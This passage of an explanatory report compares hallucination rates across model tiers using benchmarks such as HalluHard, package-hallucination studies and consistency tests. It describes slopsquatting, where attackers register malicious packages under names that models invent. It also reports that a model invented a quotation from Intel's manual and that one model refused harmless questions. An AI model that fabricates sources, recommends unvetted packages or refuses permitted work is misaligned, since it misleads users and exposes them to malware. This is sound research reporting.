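The smallest model was only 5 percentage points worse than Qwen3-14B in English, but 40 points worse in Danish. A very small model has presumably learned little Danish, and retrieval gives it facts without teaching it to read the language they are written in. Among the other four models, size made almost no difference in English or German. In Icelandic, the two largest did about 8 points better than the two mid-sized ones.

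The exact rates are uncertain because another small model marked the answers. Thoresen and Smart trained the marking model on wrong answers that GPT-5-mini had written for the purpose. It classified about 90% of tokens correctly in German and Danish, but they do not report a figure for Icelandic. They warn that it may flag too many correct answers, particularly in languages with less training text. Some of the 8–13% of Danish answers it flagged from the larger models may therefore have been correct.

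The same program marked all five models, so false alarms are unlikely to explain why the smallest did so much worse than the others. A Danish firm that tested a very small model on English documents would still have seen a rate of only 7%, and could easily have concluded that the model was good enough.

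## Follow-up questions in law, medicine, research and coding: the HalluHard test

Besides asking about documents they supply, professionals ask models open questions, such as how courts have treated a particular defence, and expect the model to find the sources. They then ask follow-up questions that build on its answers. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested such conversations with a benchmark called *HalluHard*.

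### From question to verdict

The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and academic research, and 200 on coding. After the tested model answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three rounds. The instructions for legal questions require the tested model to cite the source, including the exact page, at the end of every sentence that relies on one.

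An automated judge takes up to five cited claims from each answer and searches the web for their sources. It compares the details of each citation, such as the year and page numbers, with the real record. If the details match, it fetches the full text and checks whether the source supports everything the model attributed to it. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In law, medicine and research, the benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of checked claims that fail.

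In an example on the *HalluHard* project page, a user asks what it means for a language model to hallucinate, then asks for a simple benchmark. The model recommends SimpleQA, cites the 2024 paper that introduced it, and describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The judge finds the paper and confirms that the citation is correct. But the paper requires that answers not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination. A user who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error.

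The judge checks coding answers differently because a program can define its own functions, and a web search would wrongly suggest that they do not exist. It reads the whole answer and looks for nonexistent packages, wrong installation steps and misused functions. The hallucination rate for coding is the share of answers with at least one such error.

The judge is strict in some ways. It rejected one citation because the model gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645, and it fails any description that the source only partly supports. It is lenient in other ways, passing a claim if it cannot open the source's web page and ignoring false statements that have no citation. A person who reviewed 100 of its legal verdicts agreed with 94% of those on whether the source was real and correctly cited, and with 86% of those on whether it supported the claim. The rates are therefore better for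 comparing models than for predicting how often one will seriously mislead a lawyer.

### Results by tier

The table shows the rates in percent. The three GPT-5 models used little or no reasoning, while the Claude and Gemini models used their default reasoning setting, which is high.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 71.0 |
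| GPT-5 mini | 75.9 | 63.5 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 50.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 51.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
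| The same, with web search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |

Within each family, the average rate fell with every step up in tier. Suppose a lawyer asks a question and two follow-ups and gets 15 cited claims in all. At these rates, about ten would fail the check with Haiku 4.5 and about seven with Opus 4.5.

GPT-5 mini did slightly better than the full GPT-5 in two areas. It was 0.1 points better on medical guidelines, and in the programming language Scala it made errors in 62.0% of its answers, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5. Differences that small are probably due to chance.

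The tiers differed much more in law and coding than in research and medicine, where every model without search failed on about three-quarters or more of its claims. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because many web pages repeat a paper's title, while its detailed findings may appear only in the paper itself, so even large models have had little chance to memorize them. Similarly, neither Llama model could answer the hardest of Li's questions.

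Haiku 4.5's results show the risk of relying on tests with short answers. On AA-Omniscience, it gave less than half as many false answers as GPT-5 because it declined to answer so many questions. On HalluHard, it did worse than GPT-5, even when GPT-5 used little reasoning. One likely reason is that HalluHard checks only the claims a model makes, so a model gets no credit for declining to make others. Another is that models seem to abstain less when they write long answers. Fan and colleagues saw far more abstention when they gave some of the models a separate set of short questions.

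Size was a weaker guide when comparing models from different developers. Kimi K2, which is larger than the biggest Llama model, averaged 80.1%, slightly worse than Haiku. Release date mattered too. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and averaged 58.8% with reasoning off. Its improvement over GPT-5, also with reasoning off, was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5. All the models in the test date from the second half of 2025, so a current cheap model could well do better than the cheap ones tested.

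### Invented sources and misdescribed ones

A false citation can name a source that does not exist or a real one that does not support the claim. The table shows the rate of each type for research questions, as a percentage of all checked claims. The first column also includes real sources cited with a wrong detail. The second column is the total rate minus the first, and rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

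| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Real source does not support the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28 | 47 | 75 |
| The same, with web search | 6 | 46 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 45 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7 | 23 | 30 |

Search removed most of the invented sources for both models. But GPT-5.2 still misdescribed real sources almost as often as before, and about half of the real sources it cited did not support what it said about them. Search halved this kind of error for Opus.

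Fan and colleagues trace much of the problem to PDFs. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so the models may have had to guess a paper's contents from its title or a search excerpt. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus cited more encyclopedias, which are ordinary web pages, and this probably explains some of Opus's advantage. But an encyclopedia article that supports the claim may still be of little use to a researcher who needs the original paper.

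Search also makes a quick check less effective. Without search, a user who only checked that GPT-5.2's sources existed and were correctly cited would have caught 37% of the bad claims (28.1 out of 75.3). With search, the same check would have caught 12% (6.4 out of 52.6). To find the rest, the user would have to open the sources and read the relevant parts.

### What longer reasoning adds

Turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. It did not help DeepSeek's model, which averaged 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it. On Python questions, both GPT models made errors more often with reasoning on.

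Increasing reasoning beyond the low setting had no consistent effect. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The low setting therefore gave most of the benefit, and a better result than the more expensive medium setting.

Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three reasoning settings, but it wrote more at the higher ones. The judge sampled up to five claims per answer, for a total of 1,184 claims at the low setting and 1,454 at the high one, so the number of failed claims in the sample rose from about 547 to 651. A lawyer who paid for more reasoning would have received more sound claims, but would also have had more failed ones to find.

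Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all ran at the high setting, and Haiku's average was still nearly 20 points worse than Opus's. Fan and colleagues did not test GPT-5 nano or mini with more reasoning, so those two models might improve more than Haiku's result suggests.

With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more on the short questions, especially about obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's model tended to abstain less. AbstentionBench had found that reasoning training generally makes models abstain less, so the effect probably depends on how a developer trains its model to reason.

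### How an early mistake carries over

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later rounds. Fan and colleagues argue that models were building on their earlier errors, a pattern that Sinha and colleagues had named the "self-conditioning effect" in 2025. Before each new answer, a model processes the whole conversation again, including its own mistakes, so a paper it invented in its first answer may be cited as an established source in its third.

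On research questions, the models later repeated between 4% and 20% of their incorrect references from the first round. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated the largest share, 34 out of 166, while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 out of 256.

Errors that carry over may not be the only reason for the rise. The model that writes the follow-up questions is instructed to make them specific, so later questions may concern more obscure points. In coding, the rate fell from round to round because conversations that began with a request to build a program often narrowed to fixing a single function, which leaves less room for error.

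The count of repeated references covers only large models, so it is still unknown whether early mistakes affect small models more. Small models probably make more errors in the first round, so they have more to repeat. But among the models in the count, those with more errors did not repeat a larger share of them. DeepSeek's reasoning model had the most incorrect references, 433, and repeated the smallest share. A user who spots a false citation from a model of any size can start a new conversation so that the model doesn't process the citation again.

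### Half-known subjects

The 350 short questions were part of an experiment to find out when models guess. Some were about things that do not exist, including one about the height of the fictional Mount Everbriar. Others were about real but obscure things, including papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by little-known artists in local galleries.

Models declined to answer more often when asked about invented papers and artworks than about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented paper leaves no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure one leaves a few traces. Those are enough for the model to treat the question as answerable, but too few for it to answer correctly. A guess about an obscure paper has some chance of being right, and Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive to guess for many hallucinations.

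What counts as obscure depends on the model. A small model may have learned only some details of a court case that a large model has learned well. If so, the small model would be prone to guess on more of a lawyer's ordinary questions, though the experiment did not compare models by size.

### Whether tests without search still matter

Some people who work on AI models object to tests that turn search off. They argue that only results with search matter, because developers train their models to search the web and build search into their products. On this view, a high error rate from memory is like a lawyer's score on a closed-book exam.

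The results in research and medicine support this view, since search lowered Opus 4.5's hallucination rates in both from about 85% to 30%. The coding and law results are more mixed. Search halved GPT-5.2's rate in coding but raised it slightly in law, while it lowered Opus's rate in law and raised it slightly in coding. A test without search would have greatly overstated how often a model with search makes errors in medicine, but not how often GPT-5.2 with search makes them in law.

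The opposing argument is that a model cannot search for every statement it makes. It has to select which ones to look up, and it is likely to skip those in which it is wrongly confident. Its stored knowledge and its ability to detect gaps in that knowledge therefore still matter when search is on. HalluHard's judge does look up every claim it checks, but this is so expensive that Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in law, medicine and research. An assistant that did the same for every sentence would be slow and could easily cost more than a buyer saves by choosing a cheap model.

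Both arguments have some force, but Fan and colleagues ran search only on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. A buyer deciding between tiers needs results for cheap models with search. Search could narrow the gap between tiers, but a small model would still have to choose good search terms and describe what it finds accurately.

The Claude results allow a rough comparison between paying for a higher tier and adding search. Moving from Haiku to Opus lowered the hallucination rate by 9 points in research and 10 in medicine, while giving Opus search lowered it by a further 54 and 56. In law, moving to Opus lowered the rate by 22 points and adding search lowered it by a further 12. In coding, moving to Opus lowered the rate by 37 points, but adding search raised it by 3.

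## Software packages that do not exist: a test of impossible coding requests

One coding error that HalluHard counted against models was recommending a package that does not exist. A package is code that other programmers have published for reuse, for example to read spreadsheets or encrypt passwords. Each major programming language tends to have a central registry of packages, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. A developer types a short command with a package's name, and the computer downloads and installs it.

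Package names follow conventions, so a model can easily produce a plausible one, but no rule determines which plausible names are real. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who asks for Python code to store a password safely and gets code that relies on securehashlib, a package that does not exist. Other invented names blend two real ones. The security firm Aikido found AI agents trying to run react-codeshift, apparently a mixture of jscodeshift and react-codemod. An Aikido researcher registered the name in January 2026.

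### How an invented name becomes an attack

Trying to install a package that a model made up normally just produces an error message, but an attacker may have registered the name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) points out that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask a model common coding questions, note which nonexistent packages it recommends, and publish malicious code under those names. If the model later recommends one of them to a developer who installs it, the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

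In 2024, the researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people install packages whose names AI models have invented. He published a harmless package as huggingface-cli, a name that models had repeatedly made up. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads within three months. Aikido reports that Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

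Real attacks of this kind still seem rare. Churilov tracked 2,282 invented package names for about six months. During that time, someone registered 25 of them, and at least one contained malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

### From open-weight models to a closing gap

The first large study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Of the packages that open-weight models recommended, 21.7% did not exist, compared with 5.2% for three commercial GPT models. Size may explain part of the gap, since the open-weight models all had fewer than 50 billion parameters. But the smallest of them, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 13.6%.

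When the researchers repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts. An attacker can therefore find names that a model is likely to recommend again.

In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models the same questions and found hallucination rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly lower rate than the more expensive Sonnet 4.6.

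None of those five was a very small model. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that between 16% and 48% of the packages those models recommended did not exist. For Google's Gemma 3, the rate fell from 38% at 1 billion parameters to 18% at 4 billion, and two other model families improved by similar amounts. So on ordinary requests, size clearly matters among the smallest models, but the leading models now have similar rates.

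### Requests that no program can satisfy

In these studies, the models thought of the names themselves. But a developer may also ask for a package that does not exist, perhaps after seeing it in a colleague's message or another model's answer. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested whether models notice. They wrote 270 requests by hand, in three families:

- **Theoretical impossibilities** include tasks that contradict a mathematical result, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data while using a fixed amount of memory. Others have contradictory requirements or name a fictional algorithm.
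- **Plausible things that do not exist** include packages, software versions and language features. One request asks for serde_ultra, a made-up Rust package whose name resembles that of a real one, serde.
- **Typos and similar traps** include misspelled package names, packages from the wrong programming language, and textbook problems with a small change that makes the usual answer wrong.

The researchers also wrote 91 solvable versions, for example by replacing the fictional package with a real one. They gave all the requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters and collected one answer per request from each model.

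Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers using a note on why each request could not be met. If a model warned that a package might not exist but wrote code for it anyway, the answer counted as a hallucination. If a model corrected a misspelled name and used the real package, the answer counted as correct. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 94% of 138 sampled answers. The study's "hallucination rate" is the share of all trick requests that a model answered with a hallucination.

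Across all models, that share was 54%. The models refused 31% of the requests and gave a sound answer to the other 15%, for instance by correcting a typo. They refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so general caution does not explain the refusals.

| Size group | Models | All requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that do not exist | npm and Rust packages only | Typos and similar traps |
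|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% | 10% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% | 13% |

The largest models hallucinated far less than smaller ones on theoretical impossibilities, but only slightly less on nonexistent npm and Rust packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, failed on all 22 requests for such packages. When a user asked for the fictional dotenv-vault-lite, it supplied an install command, a list of settings and a security tip. Its overall hallucination rate was 53%, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 29% for Gemma 4 31B.

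The differences between the size groups probably overstate the effect of size alone. All four of the smallest models date from 2023 or 2024 and all five of the largest from 2025 or 2026, so better training may explain some of the improvement. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are a fairer comparison because they share a release year and a training recipe. The 117-billion-parameter model hallucinated on 26% of the theoretical impossibilities and the 21-billion-parameter one on 30%. On plausible things that do not exist, the larger model was no better, at 80% against 79%. Size seems to help more among smaller models. Qwen2.5-Coder's overall hallucination rate was 69% with 7 billion parameters and 37% with 32 billion.

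MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, was the only model to do much better on nonexistent packages, but it still failed on half of the npm and Rust requests. It also reasoned at great length, and on 28 of the 361 requests it reached its output limit before answering.

The DeepSeek model that failed on every planted npm and Rust name had invented fewer than 5% of the packages it mentioned in Churilov's test, although DeepSeek may have switched to a newer version during that test. The results differ mostly because the planted names came from the request, while in Churilov's test the model supplied the names itself. Djire and colleagues also found that a fake name in the request greatly increased errors. Error rates for Mistral 7B, their best model on ordinary requests, rose from 8–25%, depending on the language, to 47–77%. A low error rate on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence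 that a model will correct a user's mistake.

### Why a missing name is hard to notice

A model can reject many impossible requests by applying one general principle. For example, textbooks explain that exact counting needs memory that grows with the number of different items, so a model can reject any request to do it in fixed memory, however the user words it. But a model would need something close to a complete list of Rust packages to be sure that serde_ultra does not exist, because textbooks don't cover this.

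Without such a list, models seem to rely on whether a name looks wrong. They handled 86% of the misspelled package names correctly but hallucinated on 94% of the requests for fictional npm packages, whose names did not look wrong. The wording of the request may matter too. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests that asked for an example for internal documentation and on 43% of those from someone learning the language. However, each request had only one wording, so some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks.

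This seems at first to fit the idea that models run out of room for arbitrary facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a program that must recognize every name on a long list but has too little memory to store the list exactly. They prove that the most efficient solution is to accept some names that are not on the list. A program that has *b* bits of memory per real name and accepts all the real names will also accept at least 1 in 2^*b* of the fake ones. That minimum is a quarter with 2 bits per name and less than 1% with 7 bits.

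But at 7 bits for each of npm's roughly 4.2 million packages, an ideal program would need less than 4 megabytes to reject more than 99% of fake names. A model with 8 billion parameters can store about 500 times as much, by the lower of the two capacity estimates given earlier. A lack of total capacity therefore cannot explain why a model with 671 billion parameters accepted every fake npm and Rust name.

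A model may use only a small fraction of its capacity for package names. Guo and Li argue that models learn general skills such as grammar and reasoning first, because these do more to improve predictions during training. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that rules and arbitrary facts compete for limited capacity. A memorized list of packages would also soon be out of date, since PyPI grew from about 605,000 packages in January 2025 to 857,000 in July 2026.

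Models also fail to use some of the information they have learned. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. In 19% of the hallucinations in Dasu and colleagues' study, the model warned that the request might be impossible but wrote the code anyway. Part of the problem is therefore a tendency to answer even when a request may be impossible, which training can change. A developer may get a better answer by asking whether the package exists before asking for code.

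### Why code is a good field for cheap models

Instead of relying on the model's memory, a developer can use a short program to look up every package name in the public registry. These lookups are almost free, and Churilov sent nearly 15,000 of them over two days without reaching a limit. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, can also report many calls to functions that do not exist, and automated tests show whether the program gives the expected results. By contrast, HalluHard's judge had to find and read the source to check a legal citation.

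These checks work best on the errors that increasing model size reduces least. Dasu and colleagues estimate that 77% of hallucinations about plausible but nonexistent things would cause a failure when the developer tried to install, import or compile the code. For these errors, a small model with an automatic lookup could well be safer than a large one without it.

The registry lookup should come after the model has written its answer. Djire and colleagues instead gave small models five relevant registry entries before they answered. The average share of invented packages fell from 30% to 18%, but seven of the eight models invented a larger share in JavaScript. Gemma 3 1B's share fell from 40% to 3% in Rust but rose from 34% to 61% in JavaScript.

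Training a small model to avoid invented package names can also make it worse at programming. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters on answers that contained only real packages. Its rate of invented package names fell from 16% to under 3%, below that of any GPT model in the study, but the share of standard programming problems it solved fell from 51% to 25%.

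### Errors that pass the checks

A registry lookup can confirm that a package exists but not that it is safe, because an attacker may have registered a name that a model invented. Developers should also look up a name before they try to install the package, because installation alone can run the attacker's code.

Even without an attacker, a real package can be the wrong one. Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer in *Names Can Hurt* and found that half of the suspect names were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Dasu and colleagues describe a model that recommended pywfm for reading oscilloscope files. Pywfm is a real package, but it is a machine-learning tool unrelated to oscilloscopes.

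Krishna and colleagues propose comparing package names with a copy of the registry from before the model's training cutoff. A model cannot have learned about a package that did not exist yet, so a name registered later is suspicious. This check would catch an attacker who waits to see which names a model invents and then registers them, but it would also flag some legitimate new packages and miss older malware. A firm can be stricter and allow only packages it has already approved, but someone then has to keep the list up to date.

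Other errors involve no fake package. About 43% of the hallucinations in Dasu and colleagues' study were in code that would run normally but did not do what its comments or accompanying explanation described. For theoretically impossible requests, the figure was 80%, and the smallest models were the most likely to attempt those requests. A small model with a registry lookup therefore remains at a disadvantage when a request contains a hidden contradiction.

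Ordinary tests can miss these errors. When a user asked gpt-oss 120B to rely on a guarantee that Intel processors do not give, it made up a quotation from Intel's manual and wrote code that depended on the guarantee. Such code can work in every test and fail only when two operations coincide. In 13% of all hallucinations, the model solved a different problem from the one in the request, and most of these were among the 43% of hallucinations whose code would run normally. A test will catch this only if its author works from the original requirements, so if a developer lets the same model write both the code and the tests, every test may pass on a program that does the wrong thing.

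## Routine tasks and finished work: what the cheapest models deliver

Many of the jobs that firms give to cheap models are much easier than citing case law or spotting a fake software package. Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 5.5 for classifying text, extracting details from it and routing requests in high volume. A small model can get nearly every such item right, but even rare errors add up in a large batch. Suppose a model finds the renewal date in a lease with 99% accuracy. A batch of 100 leases will contain one wrong date on average, and has only a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰). To have a 90% chance of an error-free batch, the firm would need about 99.9% accuracy.

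This calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice, a model may fail mainly on leases with an unusual layout. If those leases arrive together, more batches will have no errors, but the others will contain several.

### Humanity's First Exam

Most benchmarks report average accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model gets the same easy question right every time. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests this consistency in 18 recent models with 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. Some ask the model to sort a list, edit a string of characters or follow a formatting rule. Others ask about a picture, such as how many mugs on a café table have no steam rising from them.

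The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as the names or the layout of the picture. Each model answered every question six times, without search or other tools. From the results, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

The table shows results in percent. The models used the highest reasoning setting in the study, except in the column for low reasoning. The last column covers only the families on arithmetic, lists and rules, most of which involve no pictures.

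| Model | Single attempts right | Families right 16 times out of 16 | The same, with low reasoning | Arithmetic, lists and rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 74.3 | 98.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7 | 67.6 | 35.3 | 85.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 61.1 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 41.6 | 10.9 | 70.3 |
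| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 | 8.4 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 8.6 | 46.5 |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 18 models, and the three lowest scorers were all small models. Haiku 5.5 was only 14 points behind Astra on single attempts but 51 points behind over 16. Astra gives a wrong answer about once in 45 attempts, but one wrong answer out of 16 is enough to lose the credit for a whole family. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, misreads Astra's family score to mean that it fails about one easy question in thirteen.

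Four people also tried the original question from each family with only pen and paper, and were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that made it into the test. Haiku is therefore not far behind a person on a single attempt, and Astra is ahead. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people the same question repeatedly, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than small models.

The scores overstate how often models fail at ordinary easy work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had gotten wrong. The panel included one very small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which probably failed most often. If so, the remaining questions tend to be ones that small models in particular find hard, and the gap between tiers may be narrower on a random sample of office tasks.

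Mistakes in reading pictures made up 73% of all wrong answers, so the last column is more relevant to a firm that only processes text. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have the same list price for short prompts, but Haiku got 70% of those families right every time and Luna 30%. Small models also made most of the errors in simple text procedures, with the cheapest and fastest models accounting for 111 of the 132 question-and-model pairs that had such an error. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

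Size did not always help. Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher than the more expensive Opus 5.5, though the difference is within the margin of error (about 8 points either way for each model), and Opus lost 4 points by refusing a few harmless questions.

A firm learns little from trying a prompt on one sample document. In most of the question families where the 12 best models made any errors, the errors were on only one of the four questions in the family. In one family about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. Together, the 18 models answered that question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three in 11 of 324.

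### Answers that change from one attempt to the next

Results for individual questions show whether a model fails a question every time or only some of the time. This table shows how often four attempts at the same question would be all correct, all wrong or mixed.

| Model | All four right | Mixed | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
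| GPT-6 Luna | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

Haiku gets a question wrong on all four attempts about five times as often as Astra, but it gives mixed answers roughly 30 times as often. When Astra fails a question, it nearly always fails it again. Running a job twice and comparing the answers would therefore expose many of a small model's errors but very few of Astra's. It would still miss questions where the small model repeats the same wrong answer every time.

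Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models seldom lack the ability to do these tasks, because they solve nearly every family at least once. This measure is very lenient, since a family counts as solved if just one of 16 answers across its four questions is right. Haiku solves 99.8% of families by this measure, but all four of its answers were wrong on 10.6% of the individual questions, which suggests that it does lack some of the skills.

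Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, tested ten open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They asked each model 200 questions about recurring events that took place in 2020 and 2022, and collected 150 answers to each question. They then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly several times and wrongly at other times. They used software to convert the answers into lists of numbers, as in document search, and found that correct answers to a question tended to lie closer together than false ones.

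Ricco and colleagues argue that in these cases the model has stored the fact and sometimes fails to retrieve it. That may be true of many questions, but a right answer can also be a lucky guess. If a question has ten plausible answers, about 15 of 150 random guesses will be right. It is also unsurprising that the correct answers are close together, because most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. All ten models had only the first stage of training and had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so models on sale may vary less.

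After a person has labelled 30 to 50 answers to a question, the method can sort the rest fairly accurately. This is useful for research, but of little help to an office where every document raises a new question.

Answers from public chatbots also change. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many answers were reliable, with only a handful of clear failures of consistency. In one, a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. More often, chatbots gave outdated information as current, or presented the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country.

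A chatbot may repeat an outdated figure every day, so a consistent answer isn't necessarily correct. An answer can also change for a good reason, such as a change in the law. Full Fact assessed chatbots as products and did not compare cheap models with expensive ones from the same developer.

### How finished work compares

GDPval-AA tests whether models can produce the reports, spreadsheets and slides that professional work often requires. It uses 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval, which covers a range of occupations. The model works with software tools and submits finished files. A panel of AI judges then compares two models' work on the same task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

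The company converts these comparisons into Elo scores, a rating system designed for chess players. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. On the standard scale, the higher-rated side's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the gap in points and a tie counts as half a win. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Model | GDPval-AA score | Expected wins against Sonnet 5.5 | List price per million tokens (input / output) |
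|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1840 | – | $2 / $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1620 | 22% | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1437 | 9% | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 735 | under 1% | $1 / $5 |

Sonnet 5.5 scores 220 points higher than Haiku 5.5 on GDPval-AA, so the judges should prefer Sonnet's work about 78% of the time if the benchmark uses the standard Elo scale. Artificial Analysis describes its scores as "frozen & scaled", and the true share could be higher or lower if the scaling changed the gaps between models.

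Paying for the next tier up barely improves the score on this test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) puts Sonnet two points below Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much per token. A two-point lead gives Opus an expected share of 50.3% against Sonnet.

Haiku improved by 885 points between versions 4.5 and 5.5, which came out a year apart, while its list price fell by 90%. A buyer who rejected small models for this kind of work in 2025 has good reason to test them again. But the improvement is weak evidence of better factual memory, which has grown much more slowly in small models than their other skills.

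A win also shows only that the judges preferred one piece of work to the other. Both could be good enough to send to a client, or neither could. A firm might be happy with a routine internal memo from a model that loses 78% of the comparisons.

### When one false statement spoils a document

A polished report can win a comparison despite an invented source, depending on what the judges can check. AA-Briefcase, another of Artificial Analysis' tests, has 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks. The model gets emails, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and other files, has no internet access, and can take up to 500 steps. The model's score combines the quality of its analysis, the presentation of its work, and whether the work meets each requirement on a list.

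The AI judges that check the requirements receive the finished work but not the external sources it cites. Their instructions are to assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", and not to fail a requirement because they cannot open a source. An invented citation in the right format would therefore pass. The judges can still catch other errors, such as a wrong total, if the list of requirements covers them.

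AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, three times the weight of avoiding hallucination on AA-Omniscience. A small model could therefore move up the index by producing better-looking reports without making up fewer facts, which matters to buyers who rely on the overall ranking.

Harvey LAB-AA, named after the legal AI company Harvey, penalizes false statements much more severely. In each of its 120 tasks, the model prepares a legal document, and three AI judges check it against a list of criteria. A judge passes the document only if it meets all of them. If two of the three judges pass it, the task earns two-thirds of a point. But any material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero.

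Such a strict rule makes sense for legal work. A lawyer cannot file a brief with nine real precedents and one invented one, and the invented one gives the lawyer reason to doubt the rest. A scoring system with partial credit could still rank that brief above one that was incomplete but entirely true. The word "material" leaves room for harmless slips, such as a misspelled name.

The rule also magnifies small differences in accuracy. Suppose a document makes 40 factual claims, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, 67% of its documents will contain no false claims. At 97% accuracy per claim, only 30% will. A cheap model that seems nearly as accurate as an expensive one on individual claims may therefore produce less than half as many usable documents.

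### List prices and actual costs

At list price, Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5. But customers pay for every token a model writes, including its reasoning, so the real saving depends on how much each model writes.

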